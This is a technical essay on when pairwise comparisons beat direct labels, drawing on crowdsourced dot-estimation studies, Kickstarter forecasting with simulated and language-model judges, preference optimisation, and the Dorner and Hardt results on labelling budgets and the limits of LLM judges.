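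The logistic form of the curve has some independent support. In *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* (2019), Mechanical Turk workers judged which of two items was more like a third. For the top three workers, the chance of a correct answer closely followed a logistic function of the difference between the two items' distances from the third. This result doesn't test whether the log-odds grow as a power of e, the part of the model that κ describes.

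### Close to guessing

With these estimates, a worker picks the better number about 53% of the time when the midpoint is 1 dot from the truth, 57% at 10 dots and 60% at 30. So workers were close to guessing even on questions that look easy. For the square with 32 dots, the curve gives only a 58% chance of choosing 35 over 55.

A study of this size can barely detect such accuracies. If workers are right 57% of the time, showing that they do better than chance takes about 540 votes by the usual standard of proof, more than the study collected. The accuracy scale is only 1.7 standard deviations above zero, the value at which every vote would be a guess.

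The exponent is just as uncertain. At κ = 0.328, making the target precision ten times finer multiplies the votes needed by 4.5. That factor falls to about 1.5 if κ is one standard deviation lower and rises to about 14 if κ is one standard deviation higher.

A larger study suggests that the workers were so inaccurate because many weren't really trying. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, gave ten questions with numerical answers to about 1,800 Mechanical Turk workers. A third typed in their own answers, a third chose between two numbers, and the rest chose between two numbers with the first labelled as more popular. In the model that Burghardt and colleagues fitted to the choices, some workers answer at random, some always take the first option, and the others choose the number nearer to their own guess.

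An estimated 19% of answers were random on questions about the ratio of two lengths or areas, compared with 54% on dot questions. A tenth of the remaining answers went to the first option regardless of which was correct. At those rates, workers would get even an obvious dot question right only about 71% of the time. Workers earned nothing extra for a good choice, and counting dots is tedious.

Random answers lower the accuracy scale, but they can also distort κ. If a fixed share of workers guess, accuracy levels off well below 100% far from the truth, which lowers the exponent of a single power curve fitted to all the answers. Suppose the private guesses scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 dots, and the shares of careless answers are those just given. Close to the truth, the log-odds of a correct vote are then proportional to e, so the true κ is 1. Between 10 and 30 dots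 away, they grow only as about e^0.4. Fitting the curve mostly to distant questions would therefore give an exponent similar to the one Cao and Bayati found.

Their choice of options may have had a similar effect. With 32 dots and the options 55 and 35, both numbers are too high, so under absolute error the utility gap is already at its maximum of 20. But the fitted curve depends only on the midpoint error and keeps rising as that error grows, so it can fit a gap that has stopped growing only if κ is low.

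### The price of an answer in labels and in votes

Cao and Bayati conclude that this task is well inside the region where comparisons are more efficient. Under their condition, with a single unknown number (s = 1), comparisons are more efficient at any precision finer than about 155 dots, yet the squares held only a few dozen dots. The condition is this easy to meet because it leaves out judge noise, which was very large here.

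The same estimates allow a more direct comparison. Suppose a tester has a guess that is wrong by ε dots and wants to know whether it is too high or too low, with a 5% test and 90% power. Using labels, the tester averages n direct estimates and checks which side of the guess the average falls on. If the estimates are right on average, this takes

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² · σ²/ε² ≈ 9,250/ε² labels.

Using votes, the tester shows workers two numbers equally far above and below the guess. The margin near a tie is about a·ε^κ/4, or 0.033·ε^0.328, and putting that into the formula 2.63/m² gives

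n ≈ 2,400/ε^0.66 votes.

| Error of the guess, ε (dots) | Accuracy of one vote | Labels needed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 59.9% | about 10 | about 260 |
| 10 | 57.0% | about 92 | about 530 |
| 2.7 | 54.6% | about 1,300 | about 1,300 |
| 1 | 53.3% | about 9,250 | about 2,400 |
| 0.5 | 52.6% | about 37,000 | about 3,800 |

Finding a large error takes far fewer labels than votes. Halving ε takes four times as many labels but only 1.6 times as many votes, so the two numbers become equal at an error of about 2.7 dots. At that point the tester needs about 1,300 labels or 1,300 votes to learn one thing about one picture, which one person could also learn by carefully counting the dots.

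These figures hold if a vote costs the same as a label. Burghardt and colleagues paid a dollar for ten typed answers, which took six minutes on average, and half a dollar for ten choices, which took two. At those rates a vote costs half as much as a label, and the crossover moves up to about 4.6 dots. If pay were proportional to time, a vote would cost a third as much, and the crossover would be at about 6.2 dots.

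The crossover also depends on κ, which is uncertain. With accuracy at 10 dots held at 57%, moving κ one standard deviation up or down gives a range of 1.3 to 3.9 dots for the crossover. If κ is 1, as the model with careless workers implies, there is no crossover, and labels would be nearly six times as efficient as votes at every precision. Choosing between these possibilities requires knowing how accurate workers are within about three dots of the truth. At one dot, it takes about 2,400 votes just to distinguish workers from people who are guessing.

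### Do the estimates average out?

The label formula assumes that direct estimates are unbiased, so that their average approaches the true number as more people answer. Psychologists have tested this assumption many times and often found it false.

In *Similarly oriented objects appear more numerous*, people estimated arrays of 8 to 32 items. Their average estimate was nearly right for 16 items, but it was only 20.3 for 23 items and 25.1 for 32. *Numerosity Comparison, Estimation and Proportion Estimation Abilities May Predict Numeracy* reports that most of its 238 participants also underestimated larger numbers. *Task Constraints Affect Mapping From Approximate Number System Estimates to Symbolic Numbers* describes free estimates as typically following a power function of the true number. For dots, it predicts an exponent below one, which means that estimates fall further below the true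 number as that number rises.

Not everyone shares this bias. In *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, which used 12 to 44 dots, about half the participants overestimated and half underestimated. People also seem to keep their own tendency. According to the review *Phenomenology, Quantity, and Numerosity*, De Marchi, who studied such errors in 1924, observed that people who overestimate keep doing so, as do people who underestimate. Asking the same worker again therefore removes only part of the error.

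A bias of seven dots, like the one at 32 items, would barely change σ, because it adds only about 48 to a σ² of 880. But after about 20 labels, the bias is larger than the random error in their average, and more labels don't reduce the bias. With a bias that large, no number of labels would reliably show the direction of a 2.7-dot error.

When Mechanical Turk workers estimate the number of dots in a picture, the direction of the bias depends on whether the tester takes the median or the mean. Engelhardt, Hendricks and Stærk-Østergaard (2020), in *The Wisdom and Persuadability of Threads*, collected 1,824 estimates from workers who couldn't see anyone else's, using pictures with between 55 and 1,097 dots. Workers did well with the smaller numbers, but in general the median was too low, and a few enormous answers made the mean too high.

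Such answers may also explain why σ was so large. In the laboratory study with 32 items, one person's answers had a standard deviation of only 4.8, about a sixth of σ. Differences between people account for some of the gap, but a few careless answers could account for most of it. If one worker in a hundred types a number 300 too high, that alone produces a σ of 30.

The median largely ignores such answers. If typical estimates scatter by 10 dots, twice the laboratory figure, a test based on the median needs about 1,650/ε² labels instead of 9,250/ε². Votes then become cheaper only when the error is below about three quarters of a dot, which has little practical meaning when the answer is a whole number. (This too assumes that the median is unbiased.)

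Votes can have the same bias as guesses. If people choose the option nearer to a private guess, as Burghardt and colleagues assume, the votes split evenly when the midpoint between the options is at the median guess, not at the truth. Take the square with 36 dots and the options 45 and 25. Someone who underestimates as much as the laboratory participants did with 32 dots would see about 28 and confidently choose 25, although 45 is closer to 36. A bisection search with such workers would settle near 28.

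Burghardt and colleagues fitted their model twice, once with private guesses centred on the average typed answer and once centred on the truth. Both versions fit the dot questions well, so the data don't show which is right. But the second version has to treat 69% of the choices as random, compared with 54% for the first, as one would expect if people chose by their own biased guesses.

Cao and Bayati say their model can incorporate human bias by adding a personal constant to the utility of each option. But the constant is the same for both options, so it cancels when the worker compares them and can't represent a worker who consistently sees too few dots.

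Position has a smaller effect. When Burghardt and colleagues showed two numbers one above the other, without labels, workers chose the top one 52% of the time. That is a margin of 0.02, compared with 0.033 for a midpoint error of one dot, so a tester looking for small errors has to randomize the order.

### The simulated search

Cao and Bayati simulated the bisection search using the estimated κ, a and σ. They would have liked to run it with workers, but each question depends on the earlier answers, which makes the search difficult to organize on Mechanical Turk, and the answers are expensive. They ran the simulation 100 times at each target precision, comparing the two-stage method with one that used the same number of answers but only labels.

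At a target of 0.3%, the median error of the two-stage method was about 16% of the error with labels alone. At a target of 4.3%, it was about 45%. The labels-only error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so Cao and Bayati calculate that the labels-only method would need roughly 5 to 40 times as many labels to match the two-stage method.

The direct calculation is less favorable to votes than the simulation. By that calculation, an error of 4.3 dots takes about 500 labels or 930 votes. The two results may not be comparable, because the simulation's targets are percentages. The simulated search also kept its median error within the target. If that error was well below the target, the simulation compared the methods at a finer precision, where votes have more of an advantage.

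Cao and Bayati write that the advantage of comparisons is "not an artifact of the modeling assumptions", but the simulated judge follows the fitted curve at every distance, including distances so small that 500 real answers could provide almost no evidence about them. The judge has no bias, and its accuracy declines as slowly as κ = 0.328 implies. The simulation shows how well the method would work with such a judge, but the workers may have behaved differently.

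## Forecasting crowdfunding results with simulated and language-model judges

Besides the dot questions, which each have a single number as the answer, Cao and Bayati tried comparisons on a forecasting problem with thousands of possible coefficients. The data come from Kickstarter, where people pledge money to projects such as games, films and gadgets. A campaign receives the money only if pledges reach the creator's goal by a deadline. The task is to predict the logarithm of the funding ratio (pledges divided by goal) from what was known on launch day.

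The dataset has 71,023 finished campaigns, launched between January 2024 and April 2026, and 9,828 features. Of these features, 7,000 record words in the title and short description. The rest include the goal, the category, the country and the state of financial markets that day. Cao and Bayati kept 14,205 campaigns for testing and scored each model by its test R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model accounts for. A model that always predicts the average scores about zero, and a worse one scores below zero.

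Two methods each get N queries. One uses them all for labels, which here are campaign results, and fits a Lasso. The two-stage method uses 90% for labels and 10% for comparisons that adjust the coefficients Lasso has selected.

### A judge built from the training data

To simulate an expert, Cao and Bayati trained a separate Lasso (test R² of 0.459) on all 56,818 training campaigns and used its predictions as the judge's beliefs. The simulated judge picks the candidate with the smaller mean squared distance from those beliefs, but errs at the rate given by the Bradley–Terry formula with judge noise γ of 0.01 or 0.25.

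The search adjusts the model along one direction at a time, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to the coefficients. The two candidates are a smaller and a larger step in that direction. For most projects the two steps give nearly the same forecast, because changing the coefficient for board games doesn't affect the forecast for a film. The search therefore checks 200 random projects and shows the judge the eight whose forecasts differ most between the two steps.

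The search finds the step size by probabilistic bisection but omits the repeated votes and the cap, so the experiment doesn't test the guarantee that depends on them.

The table gives average test R² over 30 runs. The last column linearly interpolates the labels-only results to estimate the R² that the two-stage method's labels would have given without any comparisons.

| N | Labels only | With comparisons, γ = 0.25 | With comparisons, γ = 0.01 | 0.9N labels and no comparisons (estimate) |
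|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.009 | 0.060 | 0.062 | – |
| 150 | 0.062 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| 200 | 0.107 | 0.119 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| 250 | 0.149 | 0.151 | 0.149 | 0.128 |
| 300 | 0.176 | 0.169 | 0.170 | 0.160 |
| 500 | 0.249 | 0.233 | 0.234 | 0.231 |

At N = 100, ten comparisons improve the model from useless to weak. With the sharper judge, the gain is 0.071 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.094). The gain is still clear at N = 150, but from N = 200 the interval includes zero. The two methods perform about equally at N = 250 to 300, and the two-stage method is worse at N = 500.

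The last column suggests that the simulated judge's comparisons add almost nothing at N = 500 but don't damage the model, while the labels they replaced would have added about 0.02. A tenth of the budget adds roughly 0.02 at every N from 150 up if it is spent on labels, but if it is spent on comparisons it adds about 0.05 at N = 150, 0.02 at N = 250 and almost nothing at N = 500.

The LNCA condition doesn't predict this crossover, although Cao and Bayati present it as an effect of the condition. With squared error and a fixed separation, κ is 1, so the target precision doesn't matter. If κ were below 1, finer targets should favor comparisons, but the opposite happened. The experiment also didn't vary the label noise, so it shows only that comparisons help when labels are few.

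A simpler explanation is that a bad model needs large corrections, and one vote is often enough to show which way a large correction should go. As more labels improve the starting model, the remaining corrections get smaller, and finding the direction of each takes more votes. The search never had many votes, and it always had fewer comparisons than coefficients to adjust. Lasso selected about 30 coefficients at N = 100 and 67 at N = 500.

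### What the judge knew and what it cost

The simulated judge's beliefs come from a linear model fitted to 56,818 labels, over 500 times as many as the learner has at N = 100. Anyone who had that model would use it to make the forecasts. Because the model is linear and uses the learner's own 9,828 features, the simulated expert is also unusually easy to imitate. A real expert might have comparable knowledge from years in the business, but it wouldn't take this form.

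The way Cao and Bayati count queries also favors comparisons. They again count each comparison as one query, although each one here asks about eight projects. If each project counted as a query, ten comparisons would be equivalent to 80 labels. The 90 labels and ten comparisons that gave an R² of 0.06 would then be equivalent to 170 labels, which would give about 0.08. However, a language model can answer at once, while a new campaign's result takes weeks to arrive.

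### Why a noisier judge cost so little

R² never changed by more than 0.002 as γ rose from 0.01 to 0.25, even though that increase makes the judge 25 times noisier. Near a tie, that much extra noise should multiply the number of votes needed by 625.

Cao and Bayati attribute this to the choice of projects, which keeps the utility gap large at almost every query. A calculation supports their explanation for the early questions. For squared error, the gap is the 2eΔ found for the optician's lenses, multiplied by the average square of the eight forecasts' movement per unit of step. In the language-model version of the experiment, a separation of 0.6 made the two predicted ratios differ by a factor of 2.5 to 4, which implies a movement of about 1.8 per unit. If the simulated judge's batches were similar, its separation of 0.2 gives a gap of about 1.3e.

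| Midpoint error e | Accuracy, γ = 0.25 | Accuracy, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 63% | nearly 100% |

The search considers steps between −0.6 and 0.6, so the noisy judge usually gets the big decisions right. It is much less reliable at e = 0.1, but a step that is off by 0.1 hardly changes the forecasts. The search uses only 10 to 50 votes in total, so it stops long before it needs enough precision for the extra noise to be a serious problem. The same noise could do more harm when an optimizer is refining a nearly finished model.

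### Language models as judges

Cao and Bayati then replaced the simulated judge with three of Anthropic's language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Each prompt gave the name, description, category, country, goal and launch date of eight projects, with two predicted funding ratios for each in random order. It also included a few finished campaigns with their results. The language model picked one forecast per project, and the majority of the eight picks decided the comparison.

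The table shows averages over ten runs. Accuracy is measured against the campaigns' real results, and the range covers the different budgets.

| Judge | Accuracy | R² at N = 100 | R² at N = 250 | R² at N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | – | −0.019 | 0.136 | 0.249 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.044 | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.067 | 0.146 | 0.212 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.64–0.70 | 0.065 | 0.143 | 0.192 |

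The crossover comes at about the same place as before. This is better evidence than the simulation because these judges weren't built from the learner's training data. But the campaigns had finished and the prompts named them, so a language model might have memorized some of the results during its own training.

At N = 100, Haiku's ten comparisons raised R² by 0.063, nearly as much as those of the almost perfect simulated judge, which is surprising given Haiku's accuracy of about 0.59. Part of the reason may be that real results depend partly on luck. A judge that picks the more sensible forecast will still be marked wrong on many individual campaigns, so 0.59 understates how well Haiku judged the forecasts. But the starting model was also so poor that almost any adjustment might have produced some of the improvement. A control run with random votes would settle this, but Cao and Bayati don't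 report one.

As N rose, Haiku's accuracy fell from 0.59 at N = 100 to 0.52 at N = 300 and above. Cao and Bayati explain that a better starting model produces candidates closer to the truth, which makes it harder to choose between them. This is the clearest measured case of accuracy falling during an actual search, but the sample is small, with only 100 comparisons across the ten runs at N = 100. If the 0.59 is a share of comparisons, its standard error is about 0.05 and the fall could be chance. If it is a share of individual projects, the standard error is below 0.02 and the fall is probably real, even allowing for some correlation within each batch.

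Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found the same pattern with far more data, although across ready-made pairs instead of within a search. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers that already had reference scores. Its accuracy rose steadily with the difference in quality, from 66.3% for small gaps to 94.1% for large ones. Direct comparison also recovered information that separate ratings had lost. When GPT-5 rated each answer out of 100, about 60% of pairs tied. Among the tied pairs in which one answer was in fact better, GPT-5 picked that answer 78.5% of the time when asked to compare the two directly.

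However, a language model's errors near a tie may not be independent. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested several models on pairs of search passages, showing each pair in both orders. Depending on the model, about 24% to 45% of the pairs ended in a tie, mostly because the preference flipped when the passages were swapped. When a model expressed a clear preference, it was right more than 85% of the time. Because position can decide a close comparison, repeating the question in the same order could produce the same answer many times. Cao and Bayati randomized the order for each project, which turns this bias into ordinary noise.

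At N = 500, the language models' comparisons made the forecasts much worse. The 450 labels alone should give an R² of about 0.23, but adding 50 comparisons by Haiku lowered it to 0.109, which is worse than Haiku's result at N = 250 with half as many labels. An accuracy of 0.52 is only 0.02 above chance, and establishing so slight a preference takes about 6,600 votes by the usual standard of proof. The search had only 50 votes and acted on each one. When votes are nearly random, each adjustment moves a fairly good model in an arbitrary direction. The full algorithm's repeated votes and cap might have prevented this.

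Accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful a judge is. Opus was slightly more accurate than Sonnet overall, but Sonnet's forecasts were better at five of the six budgets. With ten runs, most of those differences are too small to mean much.

### Active and passive choice of pairs

In all these searches, each question depends on the earlier answers. Developers of language models more often collect a batch of pairs first and then train on all the votes together. A standard method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred responses more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

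Cao and Bayati built a version of this for the Kickstarter forecasts. It starts from the same Lasso, adjusts the same coefficients and gets the same number of votes from the same simulated judge. Its candidates are passively chosen variations on the starting model. The judge uses squared error, which makes the log-odds of each vote linear in the coefficients. Training is therefore a logistic regression with a penalty for moving away from the starting forecasts.

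They also ran this regression on the pairs that the active search had generated. With γ = 0.25, the results were:

| Method | R² at N = 100 | R² at N = 250 | R² at N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | −0.009 | 0.149 | 0.249 |
| Active search | 0.060 | 0.151 | 0.233 |
| Preference fit, passive pairs | −0.022 | 0.106 | 0.200 |
| Preference fit, active search's pairs | 0.038 | 0.071 | 0.171 |

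The preference fit on passive pairs did worse than labels alone at every budget. Cao and Bayati explain that most of the pairs differed in directions where the starting model was already accurate, so the votes added mainly noise. Raising the judge's noise, γ, from 0.01 to 0.25 also lowered the passive fit's R² by up to 0.024, compared with at most 0.002 for the active search. This is good evidence that well-chosen questions can make up for a less expert judge.

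But the choice of pairs explains only part of the active search's lead. At N = 100, using the active pairs in the preference fit closed about three quarters of the gap. From N = 200 onwards, the fit did worse with active pairs than with passive ones. The best pairs therefore depend on how the learner uses the answers. Bisection tests one direction with many pairs, which helps find a single step size but gives a regression little information about the other coefficients.

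Results from language-model training are mixed. Han, Goyal and Ma (*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, 2026) propose generating many answers to each prompt and paying people to judge only the most informative pairs. Their method chooses the pairs before any votes arrive, so it does not adapt to the votes. They prove that the choice of pairs affects the final model by changing how precisely the votes determine the parameters that matter for its performance. In their experiments with film reviews and chatbot conversations, DPO needed fewer votes with these pairs than with pairs picked by common rules of thumb.

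Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from actively choosing pairs when DPO keeps collecting new ones from the model as it trains. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, with other AI models as judges. Their active method picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of answers that it rated furthest apart. These pairs gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random ones. They did seem to prevent some training failures in one of the smaller models, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed with random pairs.

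Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh answers from a capable model already vary enough for random pairs to be informative, unlike the passive pairs in the Kickstarter test. Active selection also made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. When an AI model supplies the votes, a developer could probably make better use of that time by having it judge more random pairs. If people vote instead, at a dollar a vote, even a small saving in votes may justify the extra computation.

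## Two classifiers and a fixed budget of noisy labels

The Kickstarter experiment used votes to improve a model. A developer may instead have two finished models and want to know which is more accurate. Suppose both are spam filters, which are binary classifiers because they mark each email as either spam or not spam. The developer runs both filters on the same emails and pays people to label those emails, but some of the labels are wrong.

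The usual remedy for noisy labels is to have several people label each example and take the majority answer. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that this normally wastes labels if the aim is to find the better classifier.

### Only the disagreements matter

If both filters give the same answer for an email, its label raises both scores or neither, so it can't help the developer choose. If the filters disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the label raises only one filter's score. The person labelling the email doesn't need to know that there are two filters.

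Let d be the share of examples on which the classifiers disagree, a the gap between their accuracies, and η the chance that a label is wrong. The better classifier alone is right on (d + a)/2 of all examples, and the worse one alone is right on (d − a)/2, because these shares add up to d and differ by a. Among the disagreements, the better classifier is therefore right with probability ½ + a/(2d). Wrong labels send some votes to the other classifier, which multiplies the margin by 1 − 2η:

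m = (1 − 2η) · a / (2d)

Suppose the filters disagree on 10% of emails, one is 2 percentage points more accurate than the other, and 10% of labels are wrong. The better filter is right on 60% of the disagreements and gets 58% of the votes, so its margin over one half is 0.08. The developer needs about 411 labelled disagreements, according to the vote-count formula.

The developer needs about 4,110 emails to find that many disagreements, but can run both filters first and label only the emails on which they disagree. The designer of a public benchmark doesn't know which classifiers people will compare, so they have to label all 4,110 emails.

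Testing both filters on the same emails greatly reduces the number of emails needed. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves that the estimated difference between two models is least noisy when their test items overlap as much as possible, because both models are then tested on the same easy and hard items. If the filters are 80% and 82% accurate and the developer tests them on separate emails, she needs about 15,500 emails for each filter.

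### One label or several

Three people's majority answer is more reliable than one person's. If each label is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. The table shows the effect in the example.

| Labels per example | Majority wrong | Margin | Disagreements needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.080 | about 411 | about 411 |
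| 3 | 2.8% | 0.094 | about 295 | about 885 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.098 | about 272 | about 1,360 |

Even with perfect labels, the developer would need about 263 emails on which the filters disagree. The better filter is right on only 60% of these, so a small sample can favor the worse one by chance. Relabeling the same emails reduces labeling mistakes, but labeling new ones also makes the sample more representative.

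Repeating labels is less wasteful when they are noisier, but it is never the better choice. Dorner and Hardt show that taking the majority of three labels multiplies the margin by 1 + 2η(1 − η), which is at most 1.5. Using the same number of labels on three times as many examples cuts the random scatter by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. By the vote-count formula, three labels per example therefore require at least a third more labels in total than one label per example.

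Dorner and Hardt suggest that collecting two labels, and a third only if they differ, might compete with single labels. In the example, this reduces the total from 885 labels to about 640, still well above the 411 needed with single labels. By the same arithmetic, the scheme needs at least 11% more labels than single labeling at every noise level.

### The proof

Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, one label per example gives a higher chance of picking the better classifier than any majority vote. This is difficult to prove because both strategies are then almost certain to succeed, so they had to compare two very small chances of failure.

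They used Cramér's theorem, a result about large deviations, which are cases where the average of many random values is far from its expected value. Here the deviation is a sample in which the worse classifier gets at least half of the votes. If each vote for the worse classifier counts as +1 and each vote for the better one as −1, this happens when the total is zero or more.

For any positive number t, that happens exactly when e^(t · total) is at least 1. The chance of this can't exceed the average value of e^(t · total). With n independent votes and a win probability of p for the better classifier, that average is

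((1 − p)·e^t + p·e^(−t))^n

Minimizing this over t gives an upper limit of (2√(p(1 − p)))^n on the chance of failure. By Cramér's theorem, the true chance falls at the same exponential rate, so we can use the limit to decide which strategy is better in the long run.

In the example, p is 0.58 for single labels, and each additional vote multiplies the limit by 0.987. Three single labels on different disagreements therefore cut the limit by 3.8%, while three labels on one disagreement, combined by majority vote, cut it by only 1.8%.

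To prove this in general, Dorner and Hardt start with labels that are pure guesses, which give neither strategy any information. They then show that single labels become the better strategy as accuracy rises.

The theorem doesn't specify how large the budget must be. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that single labels are best at every budget size, and they calculated the chances of success for nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, noise and sample size. They found exceptions only where both strategies were almost certain to succeed and their chances differed by about one part in a trillion, and they attribute these exceptions to rounding errors.

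### The improvement over Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's inequality is the standard way to calculate how large a test set should be, but it can greatly overstate the number of labels needed. It also gives an upper limit on the chance of failure, but that limit may be much looser for one strategy than for another, so it couldn't have settled which strategy is less likely to fail.

Suppose the benchmark designer labels every email once and wants at most a 5% chance that the worse filter ties or wins. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this with about 23,400 emails, but Cramér's limit shows that about 2,320 are enough. Hoeffding's figure is larger because the inequality accounts only for the possible changes each email can make to the difference in scores (−1, 0 or +1), not for the 90% of emails that leave it unchanged. Applied to the disagreements alone, the inequality gives nearly the same answer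 as Cramér's limit, so most of the improvement comes from accounting for how often the classifiers agree.

Cramér's bound improves less on Hoeffding's inequality when the classifiers disagree more often. Dorner and Hardt give an example with 1,500 labels that are right 75% of the time and classifiers that are 75% and 85% accurate, with independent errors. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of failing to identify the better classifier to 15%, and Cramér's bound limits it to 0.3%.

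### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that labels are right more often than not and that unlabelled examples don't count against the budget. It also requires two assumptions about where the errors fall.

The first assumption is that labels are at least as accurate on disagreements where the better classifier is right as on those where the worse one is right. This can fail if the worse classifier has learned the labellers' own mistakes, for instance because its training data included part of the test set. Suppose labels in the spam example are right 75% of the time when the better filter is right and 95% of the time when the worse one is. The better filter then gets only 47% of single-label votes, and a larger sample makes the wrong choice more likely. Taking the majority of three labels per example raises its share to 50.9%, and taking the majority of five raises it to 53.8%,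 so repetition can make the right choice more likely than the wrong one. But in Dorner and Hardt's calculations, single labels still did better in two thirds of the cases where this assumption failed.

Majority votes are less reliable when examples vary in difficulty. The second assumption is that this loss of reliability is not concentrated on examples that the worse classifier gets right. Wrong labels on those examples help the better classifier, which could give majority voting an advantage.

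Repeating labels is even less useful when some emails are harder to label than others. If people always label 80% of emails correctly and toss a coin for the rest, 10% of single labels are wrong, and so are 10% of majority votes among three labels. The developer would pay for three times as many labels without reducing the error rate.

### When to repeat a label

Repeating labels is the right choice when someone needs a verdict on one item. A moderator deciding whether to remove a post can't learn anything about it from labels on other posts. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of five labels has a 0.9% chance of being wrong. Bisection searches repeat votes at a single query for the same reason.

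Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for measuring one classifier's accuracy rather than ranking two. If errors are independent, a classifier that is 90% accurate scores only 82% against labels that are wrong 10% of the time. It scores about 88% against the majority vote of three such labels per item.

New examples can also be expensive, as when each one is a medical scan of a new patient. If finding another disagreement costs as much as c labels, the developer needs a budget of 411·(1 + c) labels with one label per disagreement and 295·(3 + c) with three. Three labels are cheaper once c is above about 4. Only one example in ten is a disagreement, so this happens when a new example costs more than about 0.4 times as much as a label. If the developer has only 300 disagreements and can't get more, the chance of detecting the difference is 79% with one label each and about 90% with three.

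The choice can also differ when the labels are for training. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples became more important than adding new ones as the noise increased.

Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, even when one label per item is best for the final test. The repeated labels show where people disagree and whether the instructions need to change.

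### When people disagree about the answer

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied the same trade-off with simulations based on five sets of human labels, such as judgments of whether a comment is toxic. They simulated two models, one that answers as people do and one that is slightly worse. In one simulation with 2,500 toxicity labels, the better model had the higher accuracy 86% of the time when 2,500 comments got one label each, 70% when 500 comments got five each, and 65% when 250 comments got ten each.

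One or two labels per example were best for accuracy in four of the five datasets, which had two to five possible answers. The fifth had 12, and there the best choice was 100 labels on each of five examples. In simulations with artificial data, the best number of labels per example rose from one with two possible answers to 10 with five and 80 with 12. Dorner and Hardt's theorem covers only two possible answers, and they had suggested that repeated labeling might do better when there are more.

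Labelling each example several times also helped when the aim was to match the whole range of human answers. A predicted 60–40 split can be compared with people's opinions only if several people have labelled the same example. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) therefore recommend more examples for testing agreement with the majority, and often more than ten labels per example for testing agreement with the full range of opinion.

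These simulations assumed independent labels, but in practice one person usually labels many examples. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this in toxicity labels, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. The number of labels needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, though one label per comment was still best. For two other datasets, 40 and 100 labels per example were best.

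Those higher numbers don't contradict the theorem, even where there are only two possible answers. In both sets of simulations, each model's answer is the majority of several simulated responses, and the number of responses equals the number of labels per example. Adding labels therefore also changes the models' answers, whereas Dorner and Hardt compare two fixed classifiers.

### Judges no more accurate than the models

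A language model can label examples far more cheaply than people can, but its errors may not be independent of the classifiers' errors. Suppose two classifiers are right on every example that the model labels correctly, and on some others too. They can then disagree only where the model's label is wrong, and that label always matches the answer of the classifier that is wrong. If the model is 80% accurate and the classifiers are 85% and 90% accurate, their measured accuracies are 95% and 90% respectively, so the worse classifier scores higher.

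*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that such a judge ranks any set of binary classifiers in exactly the reverse order. Real judges rarely do this badly, but when Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, judged the ten leading models on that test, its ranking was very different from the true one.

Even a judge that is right 95% of the time can overstate or understate a model's score by 5 points. To reliably rank two models that are 2 points apart in the worst case, a judge must be right more than 99% of the time on each.

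A tester can correct the judge with a small number of true labels, using a method called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large set of answers. The tester measures the judge's average error on a smaller set with true labels and subtracts it from the judge's average score on the large set. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, each true label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, however many answers the judge scores.

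Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are no more accurate than the model's answers. The judge can then at best halve the number of true labels needed to measure the model's accuracy. Suppose the model and the judge are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Half of the answers the judge marks as wrong are then right. By the formula, 1,000 true labels plus unlimited verdicts from this judge measure the model's accuracy about as precisely as 1,640 true labels alone.

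In tests on MMLU and on expert comparisons of chatbot answers, the saving was usually smaller than the limit. With yes/no verdicts, the value of a true label more than doubled only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead helped somewhat. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the limit depends only on how accurate the judge is compared with the model.

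If the judge makes only a fraction f of the model's errors, the limit on label savings rises from a factor of 2 to 2/f, so a judge with a tenth of the errors could make each true label worth up to 20. A judge is most likely to be this much better than the model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

The limit assumes that the tester has to measure the judge's errors afresh for each model, so a tester who already knew them could also avoid it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that builds the judge's rates of correct and false approval into the estimate. In the example with 90% accuracy, a tester who knew both rates exactly could work out the model's accuracy from the judge's verdicts alone. But if the tester believed that the judge approved 91% of right answers when the true rate was 90%, the estimate would be about 1.1 points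 too low, more than half the gap between the two spam filters.

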